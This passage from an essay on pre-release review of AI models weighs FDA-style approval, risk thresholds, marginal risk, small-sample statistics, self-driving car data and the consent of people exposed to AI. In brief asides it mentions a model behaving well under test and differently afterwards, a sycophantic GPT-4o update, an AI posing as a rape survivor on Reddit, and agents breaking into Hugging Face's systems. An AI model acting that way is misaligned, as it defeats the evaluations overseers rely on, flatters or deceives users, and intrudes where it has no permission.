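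The same reasoning suggests that a single standard of proof for all AI models would be wrong. If two models are equally dangerous, one that helps hospitals find and fix security flaws in their networks deserves a more lenient standard than one that writes slightly better advertisements. But Isakov and his co-authors could make their calculations because statisticians had already measured how much death and illness each disease causes.

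### Why general-purpose models resist the method

A reviewer could fill in the FDA's form for an AI system that reads chest scans. The condition is lung disease, the alternative is a radiologist, and the main risks are missed tumours and needless biopsies. The form makes much less sense for a frontier model that drafts letters, finds flaws in software and talks to lonely teenagers, because the model has no single condition to treat and no defined group of patients. A developer can restrict some uses, for example by giving only approved organisations access to a model's cyber abilities, and a reviewer could assess each permission separately. This doesn't solve the problem for ordinary chatbots, which people use for almost anything.

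An AI product can also change after it is approved. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug molecule stays the same, so researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. But customers can train an AI model further on their own data, or build it into software that lets it act on their behalf, so evidence about the version a reviewer approved may not apply to the version in use.

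The chance of serious harm, p, may be harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they have good statistical methods for estimating how often it occurs. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than that, because nobody has imagined some of the outcomes. Testers can try to provoke a model into misbehaving, but mostly in ways they have already thought of. Similarly, the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

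The value of s is doubtful too. A capable model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. If so, the test is least likely to catch the models that most need catching. The formula does not account for this because it uses one value of s for every harmful model.

Reviewers can avoid some of this difficulty by working backwards to the break-even probability. In the example, a one-month delay breaks even when p is B × T divided by s × L, or about 1.7%. People who disagree about whether the danger is 5% or 20% can then agree on the delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo use a similar method to infer how much weight a regulator's existing standards give to each kind of mistake. Working backwards is less useful for the worst harms. If L is ten times larger, the break-even probability falls to about 0.17%, and nobody can say with much confidence whether a new model's risk is above or below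 that.

L is also an average of very different outcomes. Liver damage affects only the patient who took the drug, but a pathogen or self-spreading malicious software can reach millions of people who never used the model. Suppose a harmful model normally causes a loss of 1,000, but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 901,000. The average loss is 10,000, as in the example, and nine-tenths of it comes from the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the average loss falls to 1,900 and the test avoids an expected loss of only 23, so even one month of delay is too long. If the chance is 3%, the test avoids an expected loss of 336, and a three-month delay is worth it. Reviewers would have to estimate this chance even though such a catastrophe has never happened.

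Some of these losses are also irreversible. A developer can end a delay but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. This is a reason to wait somewhat longer than the formula implies, at least when better evidence is expected.

If a reviewer multiplies the harm of an imagined end of the world by any probability above zero, the result outweighs the benefits of every model, including harmless ones. Carpenter and Ezell warn against rules based on this calculation and argue that reviewers should also consider how people would act to limit the damage.

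The benefit, B, is also hard to estimate because it is the improvement over whatever people would use in the meantime. If a rival already sells a similar model, the public loses little from a month's delay, although the developer may lose many customers. The rival's model also lowers L, because a criminal could use that one instead. A competitor's launch can therefore change both B and L and reverse the decision in either direction. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a careful assessment might be out of date by the time the reviewer signs it.

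The total also conceals who gains and who loses, which matters if they are different people.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold avoids most of the estimates needed to weigh benefit against risk, because it leaves benefits out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks between limits like these, safety engineers often use a rule called ALARP, which requires reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". ALARP takes cost into account, but cheap electricity cannot justify a plant whose risk is above the upper limit.

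The best argument for a risk threshold is that officials can set it before they know which company it will affect or how much money is at stake. By the time a model is ready, the developer has sales forecasts and enthusiastic testers, while the harm is still hypothetical. A reviewer who weighs the two will be tempted to trust the firmer numbers, nearly all of which favor release. A threshold also protects people who would share the danger but get none of the benefit.

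The drawback of a threshold is that it treats two equally risky models alike, even if one would speed up cancer research and the other would make better video games. Whoever settled on one in a million for nuclear plants also had some idea of what nuclear power was worth, so the threshold contains a rough judgement of benefit that officials made once, in advance, for all plants.

AI thresholds have a further problem, because most of them measure capability. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours restricts how often an accident may happen, whereas OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect this context, which makes it harder to tell how strong the safeguards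 should be. However, reviewers can estimate capability with existing tests, whereas estimating risk requires the probabilities they lack.

Companies apply their thresholds to one danger at a time. A model could fall just below the limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation and still pose an unacceptable risk overall. There is no agreed way to add these risks together. The European code of practice requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and later improvements in the model, but companies' own frameworks often leave one out.

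### Marginal risk

Developers increasingly argue from marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk from some baseline. If a textbook or a rival's chatbot already gives instructions for a dangerous experiment, releasing another model that gives the same instructions adds little risk. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

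This reasoning is sound. A decision should depend on the difference it makes, so L in the formula should mean the additional loss. A reviewer who ignored the alternatives might block a model without making anyone safer.

Developers can choose the baseline they compare a new model's risk against. Ziosi and colleagues found them using human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can climb while each increase looks small, which researchers call the "boiling frog" problem. For example, if each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, a reviewer who considers 5% negligible will approve all of them, and after ten releases the risk will be 63% higher than at the start.

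Comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' models makes review less reliable, because two companies can each use the other's last release to justify their next. OpenAI has left itself room to justify releases this way even for models with critical risk. Even if two rival models are equally capable, releasing the second gives more people access to the capability, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

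A fixed baseline would remove much of the problem. A regulator could compare each model with the tools available on a certain date and limit the total increase in risk since then. The comparison would get harder over time, but the regulator would at least notice that risk was rising.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous technologies with high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. This seems right for catastrophes but less convincing for familiar harms, such as bad medical advice or flattery, where reviewers can collect evidence of both benefits and harms. A reviewing body could sensibly set a fixed limit on severe and irreversible harms and weigh benefit against risk below that limit, one use at a time where possible.

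For choices in between, the same paper mentions robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one with acceptable results in most of them. Release to a limited group might do well by this standard, since it gives up some benefit if the model is safe and avoids much of the loss if it isn't. The method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

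### Would an FDA for AI cost lives?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval would cause harm by delaying useful models. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models are often replaced in 10 to 15 months. Delaying a drug harms patients with one disease, but delaying a model could slow diagnosis, drug discovery and network security all at once. The paper also argues that officials would be too cautious, because the public blames them when they allow something harmful but rarely when they delay something useful.

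In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro writes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He argues that determined criminals would use foreign or freely downloadable models instead, so Americans would face the delay and gain little safety.

A reviewer who gets blamed only for wrong approvals will act as though B were close to zero, and will demand more testing than the public would want. Any reviewing body would need some pressure in the other direction, such as deadlines or published figures on its delays.

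The strongest reply is that beta blockers are a poor guide to the harm of delaying an AI model. Heart patients waited years for a type of drug they did not have, whereas a user who waits a month for a new model still has the previous one, which was the best available until a few weeks earlier. The public loses the improvement between the two models for a month. These delays don't necessarily add up. If developers keep working on the next model during each review, a steady one-month review leaves the public one month behind, however many generations pass. The lag would grow only if developers needed the revenue or experience from one release to build the next, which is probably true to some extent.

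The 10 to 15 years are also a misleading estimate of the regulator's delay. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, and that the agency's own decision costs much less. Those experiments also produce much of the value of approval, because a regulator usually wants more proof than the company would, so companies test more. Without the regulator's power to refuse, doctors would know less about which drugs work. Critics tend to leave this out when they compare drug approval with a world in which patients get the same drugs sooner. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a reviewer with a veto could have insisted on one.

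This reply supports only a short review that makes developers produce better evidence. With the invented figures above, and assuming no false alarms, a delay of more than about five weeks is no longer worthwhile.

Castro's argument about foreign models depends on how good those models are. If people can already download an equivalent, blocking an American model achieves little. If the foreign models are six months behind, a delay gives banks and hospitals time to repair their systems before criminals have the same tools. The essay against an FDA for AI supports early access for cybersecurity defenders, which means that everyone else waits, so its authors seem to agree that a delay can do more good than harm. They disagree with supporters of approval about how long a delay should last and whether the government should be able to impose it.

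## How much long-term safety data can be required?

American, European and Japanese regulators agreed in the 1990s on how many people should take a long-term drug during its development, and for how long. Their guideline, published by the European Medicines Agency as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs that patients will take for more than six months for conditions that do not threaten life. About 1,500 people should take the drug, including those who take it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

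These are small numbers for a medicine that millions of people may take for decades. The regulators reasoned that most side effects begin in the first few months and are most frequent then. They added the one-year group because some serious effects might appear later, and they acknowledged that they had chosen its size largely by judgement. They do not expect the trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

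### The rule of three

Some short algebra shows what a trial of a given size can rule out. Suppose a drug harms a fraction r of the people who take it. The chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − r, and the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a trial of n patients finds no cases, the highest rate still worth taking seriously is the one at which such good luck would happen only 5% of the time:

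(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. Under this rule, a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death divides three by 60 and can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 5%.

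The drug guideline contains the same calculation. If none of its 100 patients has a serious side effect during a year of follow-up, we can be reasonably confident that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%. If none of all 1,500 patients suffers a particular harm, that rules out only rates above 1 in 500. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,500.

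A harm rate of 1 in 500 may be tolerable for a drug with a few thousand users, but the same rate would affect far more people if a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users. The table shows how many of those users could still be harmed even if nobody was harmed in the trial.

| Users watched without a case | Highest rate not excluded | Possible cases among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 36 million |
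| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2.4 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

A popular chatbot reaches 300,000 users within hours of its release, but those users provide little long-term safety data unless somebody follows them up. The company's logs record what people typed, but usually not whether they later lost a job, left a marriage or went to hospital. A reviewer learns much more from 1,500 patients who see a doctor every month than from a million users whom nobody follows up.

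The rule also assumes that investigators would recognise a case. That is reasonable for a rare kind of liver failure, but much less so for depression or suicide, which happen anyway, so a reviewer has to look for an increase over the usual rate. Suppose some harm already affects 10 people in 100,000 each year, and a chatbot raises that to 11. The increase is again 1 in 100,000, or 12,000 extra cases a year among 1.2 billion users. A randomised trial would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. No trial will ever be that big, so a harm of this sort could go on for years without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

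The rule can also mislead by overstating risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement compounds when people combine several estimates. If researchers look for ten different harms in a trial of 1,500 people and find none, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 500 for each harm, and adding the ten limits gives a total risk of up to 1 in 50. But since no one in the trial suffered any of the harms, the limit for the risk of suffering at least one of them is also 1 in 500.

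The drug guideline's numbers are a starting point. Regulators ask for more data when there is a specific reason to expect late harm, for example from animal studies or a related drug. They also ask for more when the benefit is small, uncertain or limited to a fraction of users, or when the drug may add to an illness that is already common. A chatbot sold as a companion arguably meets all of these conditions, so by the guideline's logic it should face a larger and longer study than an ordinary drug.

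### Counting miles

The best-documented attempts to establish an AI system's safety by counting failures involve self-driving cars. In the 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, published by the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the statistical rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

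That is the best case, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they killed people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used.

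California dealt with the uncertainty by approving self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public, while another state agency decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

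The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. The earlier stages had not revealed how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath it, since such accidents are very rare. The permits were still useful because the state could withdraw them within weeks, but its decisions depended on the information it received, most of which came from Cruise.

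Waymo has since produced much better evidence. According to the company, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

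The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and outsiders can download the data. An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute that American insurers fund, found broadly similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) breaks this down by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

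Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not settle whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in fatalities. More importantly, the company collected nearly all of this evidence by deploying the cars, so no regulator could have had it beforehand. If California had required that many miles before the first driverless ride, the evidence would never have existed, and human drivers would presumably have injured some people who are now unhurt. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes this case for early deployment.

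I have large reservations about applying this success to chatbots, because their harms are harder to count than car crashes. A crash is visible at once, and the police have recorded human crashes for decades. Even with those records, the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but it is 71% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco, where human drivers do much worse. For a chatbot that lonely people talk to at night, nobody knows the baseline, since some of them would otherwise have called a friend and others would have talked to no one.

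Cars can also accumulate miles in parallel, so a thousand cars driving for a day supply roughly as much evidence about crashes as one car driving for a thousand days. Observing more people does not replace observing them for longer when a harm builds up within each person. If it takes two years of daily use for someone to become dependent on a chatbot, a company can monitor a hundred million new users for a month without seeing any cases of dependence.

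### What is known about slow harms from chatbots

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, which is large and long for the field. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some typed, while others spoke to either a neutral or a more engaging voice. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked.

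Users of the voice chatbot seemed at first to be less lonely and less emotionally dependent than users of the text version, but the difference shrank among the heaviest users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Most clearly, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

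That last result does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Even if none of the 981 participants had come to serious harm, the trial could have ruled out only harms affecting more than about 1 in 330 people within the month. The trial is good evidence about how design choices affect ordinary users over a few weeks, but it offers only a hypothesis about what happens after two years.

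The evidence on loss of skill is a little firmer, because researchers can take the tool away and measure how people perform without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one. On a later exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A harm to learning can therefore appear within a few sessions, and a trial that tests for it can detect it before release.

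Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In four Polish clinics, doctors began using AI software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, and the findings may not apply to chatbots. If the effect is real, a conventional safety study would miss this sort of harm, because the patients examined with the AI were fine.

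Long-term harms may also fall on people who took no part in a study, such as the patients of a doctor who has lost a skill. A research ethics board would not catch these harms because, under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

The FDA has begun to consider the problem for products sold as treatment. In November 2025 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence to require before a generative AI device for mental health goes on sale, and how companies should monitor the device afterwards. The agency had not authorised any such device by then. A therapy chatbot is an easier case than most, because investigators can compare it with ordinary therapy or a waiting list. Companies make no medical claims for general chatbots, so the FDA's question mostly does not cover them, even when people use them for therapy without a doctor's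 involvement.

### Studying a product that keeps changing

If a regulator required a two-year study of GPT-5.6 starting on its release day in July 2026, the results would not be available until the summer of 2028. OpenAI replaced the model within two months. Requiring the company to keep the model unchanged until the study ended would leave users with its original faults and outdated abilities. Without that requirement, the model studied might no longer be on sale when the results came out.

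Reviewers could carry evidence over from one version to the next. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases, and notes that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers together in studies of automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable if the versions are alike in the respects that matter. Some of the likely causes of dependence on chatbots, such as a voice, memory of earlier conversations, or constant availability, belong to the product more than to a particular model. We could therefore learn something useful about the next chatbot with memory from a long study of people who use an earlier one.

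But a safety record pooled across software releases can hide a bad one. Suppose Waymo released software that caused serious crashes at five times its average rate. The expected number of serious crashes over the first 10 million miles would be only about 0.55, so there would be a 58% chance of none, and the long-run total would still look excellent. A single change can also alter a chatbot's behaviour within days, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

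Common, milder harms give earlier warning. If the same faulty software caused injuries of any kind at five times the usual rate, it would be involved in about 34 injury crashes over those 10 million miles instead of 7, a difference large enough to notice. A developer could test each new model for flattery, or for encouraging users to withdraw from friends, and compare its scores with those of earlier versions that researchers have followed for longer. This works only if the early sign predicts the later harm, which takes at least one long study to establish.

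#### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer expose more people only as it rules out rarer harms. If 30,000 closely followed users show no cases of a harm, the developer has ruled out a rate above 1 in 10,000 and can expand to 300,000 users. The size of each stage should depend on how bad the harm would be and how many people would eventually be exposed. If each stage lasts only a week, though, it will miss harms that take longer to appear, however many people take part.

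The first users matter more than their number suggests because they have always used the system longest. If the developer keeps following them, problems may appear in this group months before they appear among other users. Reviewers therefore have some reason to require that a few thousand early users remain under study after the general release. Choosing them at random would also help, because people who volunteer to try new software are unlikely to resemble some of its later users, such as lonely sixteen-year-olds.

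#### Approving first and studying later

Conditional approval would allow the product to be released while the long study continues. Drug regulators vary in how much data they require before approval. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, companies had to submit the one-year data before approval in the United States and Japan, but could submit it afterwards in Europe. Japan accepted data from as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor the drug once it was on sale.

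Once companies have approval, they lose much of their reason to finish the remaining trials quickly. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 drugs approved under the FDA's accelerated procedure had unfinished trials meant to confirm their benefit, and 35 of those drugs had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

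An AI regulator would need the same power, probably in a stricter form. A drug company with an overdue trial still sells the drug being tested, while an AI developer could wait a few months and declare the study obsolete. The condition would have to attach to the product line, so that replacing a model did not cancel the obligation. I think the most useful study would follow people instead of models. Researchers would enrol a large group before release, record which systems each person used and how much, and keep the group going through every update. They could not easily tell which version had caused any harm, but they would detect the harm itself.

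#### Watching after release

Post-market surveillance has repeatedly found risks that drug trials missed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the agency later withdrew the product, added its most serious type of warning, or issued a safety communication about a new risk. Only three were withdrawn, so most of these drugs stayed useful with better warnings. The first such event typically came about four years after approval, by which time a frontier model would be several generations out of date.

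Surveillance also requires data on how many people were exposed. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) explains that the insurers' institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage for the other companies. The researchers also had to read and classify written crash descriptions, and their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

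All this was for crashes, which companies must report to a federal agency in a standard format. No comparable requirement exists for psychological harm from chatbots. A journalist may report that a man became delusional after months of conversation with a chatbot, and a doctor may have seen two similar patients, but neither knows how many people had similar conversations without becoming ill. The developer could supply that number, and hospitals could count some of the people who did become ill, but at present nobody has a duty to combine the two figures.

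### Harms that counting cannot exclude

None of these methods works for a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Suppose the public would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a frontier model causes one. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without such a catastrophe to show that a model met this standard. Observing ten similar models at once would still take 3,000 years, and developers replace models in months.

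Billions of harmless conversations do not help much either, because they do not represent the dangerous cases, and the rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A reviewer cannot learn from a conversation about a recipe what the model would do for a competent biologist with bad intentions, who may be one user in a hundred million and may not have arrived yet. A model could also behave well until it gets an opportunity it has never had before. Cruise's unusual situation turned up after a few million miles and injured one person, but a reviewer needs to prevent even the first case of a catastrophe.

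A reviewer's opinion of a model after a year without a disaster should depend on their opinion beforehand. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After a year without one, the 1% falls to about 0.9%. A colleague who began at 20% would still be at about 18%. Neither has learned much, and they still disagree. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened should use all the information they have and say so, since supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting answers. For catastrophic risk from AI, almost all the evidence comes from sources other than the model's safety record.

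Aircraft engineers have long had to show that a new airliner will fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, without flying it for that long. They measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup once in 10,000, both fail together about once in a billion hours, provided that nothing can disable the two at once.

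The equivalent for AI is a safety case. A developer might argue that its model cannot design a pathogen, and support this with tests in which experts try to get useful help from it. If the model can design one, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it, such as training that makes it refuse and a separate program that screens its answers. Waymo also bases its claim that a new release is safe enough on a safety case rather than on its mileage. Some of the evidence comes from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

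This kind of evidence has the great advantage that it can exist before release, but it is easier to get wrong than a count. Waymo could reconstruct those crashes because they had happened, whereas testers of a frontier model have to imagine how it might fail. Multiplying failure rates, as is done for aircraft, also requires independent safeguards with known failure rates. If one cleverly worded request can get past both the model's training and the screening program, having two safeguards is not much better than having one. A safety case that a model lacks a dangerous ability is stronger than one that relies on safeguards, because fewer things have to work. As models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to show that theirs lack dangerous abilities.

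## Can the people exposed to an AI system consent to the risk?

Testing cannot remove all the risk of an AI system before release, so somebody has to accept the remaining risk. In a drug trial, the participants accept it for themselves. Most people exposed to an AI system are not asked for consent, and many could not validly give it.

### What valid consent requires

To get consent for a study, researchers must give people the relevant information, including the study's purpose and risks. People must understand that information, agree voluntarily, and be free to leave at any time without penalty. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Even in these trials, volunteers can ask questions, take time to decide, and get follow-up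 care after withdrawing.

Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has done much less than this. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) say that the language of today's licence agreements would not count as informed consent. They would require a company to tell people they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.

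Better-worded terms would only partly help, because the company may not know the risks either. Ibo van de Poel (2015) points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that the information a rational person would need to decide whether to consent is sometimes unavailable for a new technology. OpenAI had not measured flattery when it released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so even an honest consent form would not have mentioned it. Many users had also accepted the terms before that version existed.

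Users have some real choice. An adult who tries a chatbot out of curiosity can ignore it or close the account, although closing the account won't undo any harm or remove what a model has already learned from the conversations. An employee whose company requires the software has less choice, and a child cannot give valid consent alone.

People subject to someone else's use of AI are less able to consent to the risk than people who choose to use it themselves. A job applicant may not know that software ranked her application, and a patient may not know that software analyzed his scan. If they do know, refusing may mean giving up the job or the treatment. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, examines a stark version of this problem in "live-in laboratories", homes where researchers test new technology on the residents. A resident who withdraws has to move out. Mollen argues that losing a home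 is a penalty and so conflicts with the right to withdraw. By the same reasoning, an employee who can avoid an AI system only by resigning isn't free to withdraw from its use.

Bystanders have no say. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had no contract with Uber, and according to Mollen, nobody had told the public about the experiment. Hugging Face was also a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

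Bystanders could not withdraw from the risk even if they were told about it. A doctor can stop giving one patient a drug and continue the trial with the others. But if one person refuses the risk that a stranger will use a model to shut down the local hospital, the developer can respect that refusal only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Van de Poel objects that requiring individual consent would therefore give each affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society.

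| | Users who accept terms | People subject to others' use | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | General terms; some risks unknown even to the developer | Often none | Usually none |
| Understanding | Doubtful | Impossible if nobody tells them | Impossible if nobody tells them |
| Voluntariness | Reasonable for adults using it privately | Weak if refusal costs a job or a service | None |
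| Withdrawal | They can stop, but cannot undo past effects | Only by giving up the job or service | None |

### Facebook and Reddit

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. It showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word in every thousand. Facebook and Cornell University researchers published the results in 2014, causing a public outcry because the company had tried to change people's moods without telling them.

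The researchers replied that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. *Forbes* then reported that the company had added "research" to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment. Cornell's review board had not examined the study, because Facebook had collected the data before the Cornell researchers became involved and the board regarded it as existing data. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of planning this, but he points out that others could deliberately avoid university ethics review by having a company do the part of a study that requires it.

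In the second dispute, researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months in 2024 and 2025 posting AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted over 1,700 comments from more than a dozen accounts. According to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, the AI posed as a rape survivor and as a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also used AI to infer users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their old posts, to make the replies more persuasive. Forum rules required people to disclose AI-generated posts, but the researchers told the moderators only afterwards.

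The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. One critic, Matt Hodgkinson, noted that the researchers had falsely told the AI model that participants had consented.

Unlike the Facebook study, the Reddit study had an independent reviewer, an ethics committee at the university, which looked at the project beforehand. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. That advice was not legally binding, and the committee could not stop the study.

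### Is an experiment worse than an untested launch?

Michelle Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, defends some experiments without consent. She gives the example of a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would object if the executive sent everyone the old letter or everyone the new one. But if she sent each version to a randomly chosen half to find out which works, people might be outraged that she experimented on them.

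Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". If it would be acceptable to send either letter to everyone, sending each letter to some employees doesn't expose anybody to anything worse, and the company can learn which letter is better. Employees could not have given informed consent to the effects of a single untested policy either, since nobody knew what those effects were.

Researchers dispute how commonly people object to comparing two policies that they find unobjectionable separately. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* summarises research by Meyer and colleagues that found this reaction. Mazar and colleagues replicated the original finding, but concluded from six modified versions that it was neither generalisable nor robust. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies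 that the modified versions changed too much to justify that conclusion. Meyer's moral argument does not depend on how common the reaction is.

Meyer partly defends Facebook. Some studies had suggested that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, and others had suggested that gloomy posts made users gloomy too. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question. Meyer thinks ignoring the possible harm would have been worse than testing for it, but she says the researchers should have sought ethics review and told users afterwards.

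The argument does not excuse the Zurich experiment, because Meyer limits it to low-risk tests of a practice on people whom the practice already affects and who stand to benefit from the results. The Zurich team had no existing relationship with the forum's users. Its invented rape survivor was a new deception that no company policy would otherwise have exposed people to.

Applied to AI, Meyer's argument implies that consent rules could discourage testing. Suppose the law required signed consent for a trial of a new chatbot on 1% of its users, but not for releasing it to all of them. A company in a hurry would skip the trial. More people would then face the same unknown risk, with no comparison group to reveal the harm. The usual boundary between research and practice already discourages trials to some extent, since review boards examine studies but mostly don't review products.

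The problem is milder under the EU's AI Act. A company that wants to test high-risk recruitment software on real applicants outside a supervised trial scheme must get their informed consent. Once the software is on sale, an employer must tell applicants it is being used but doesn't need their consent under the Act. This difference is easier to defend because the maker must complete a conformity assessment before selling the software.

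Meyer also allows for prohibiting a practice until it has passed trials, rather than testing it on users or imposing it untested. She thinks this is probably a good idea for some innovations outside medicine, if serious harm is likely enough. A consent rule for AI should therefore apply to companies whether or not they study their products. Review before deployment would cover both groups, and might require companies that don't collect evidence to start.

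### Research without individual consent

Research ethics already allows some studies without consent. Under the Common Rule, as Sen and colleagues set it out, a board can waive consent on four conditions:

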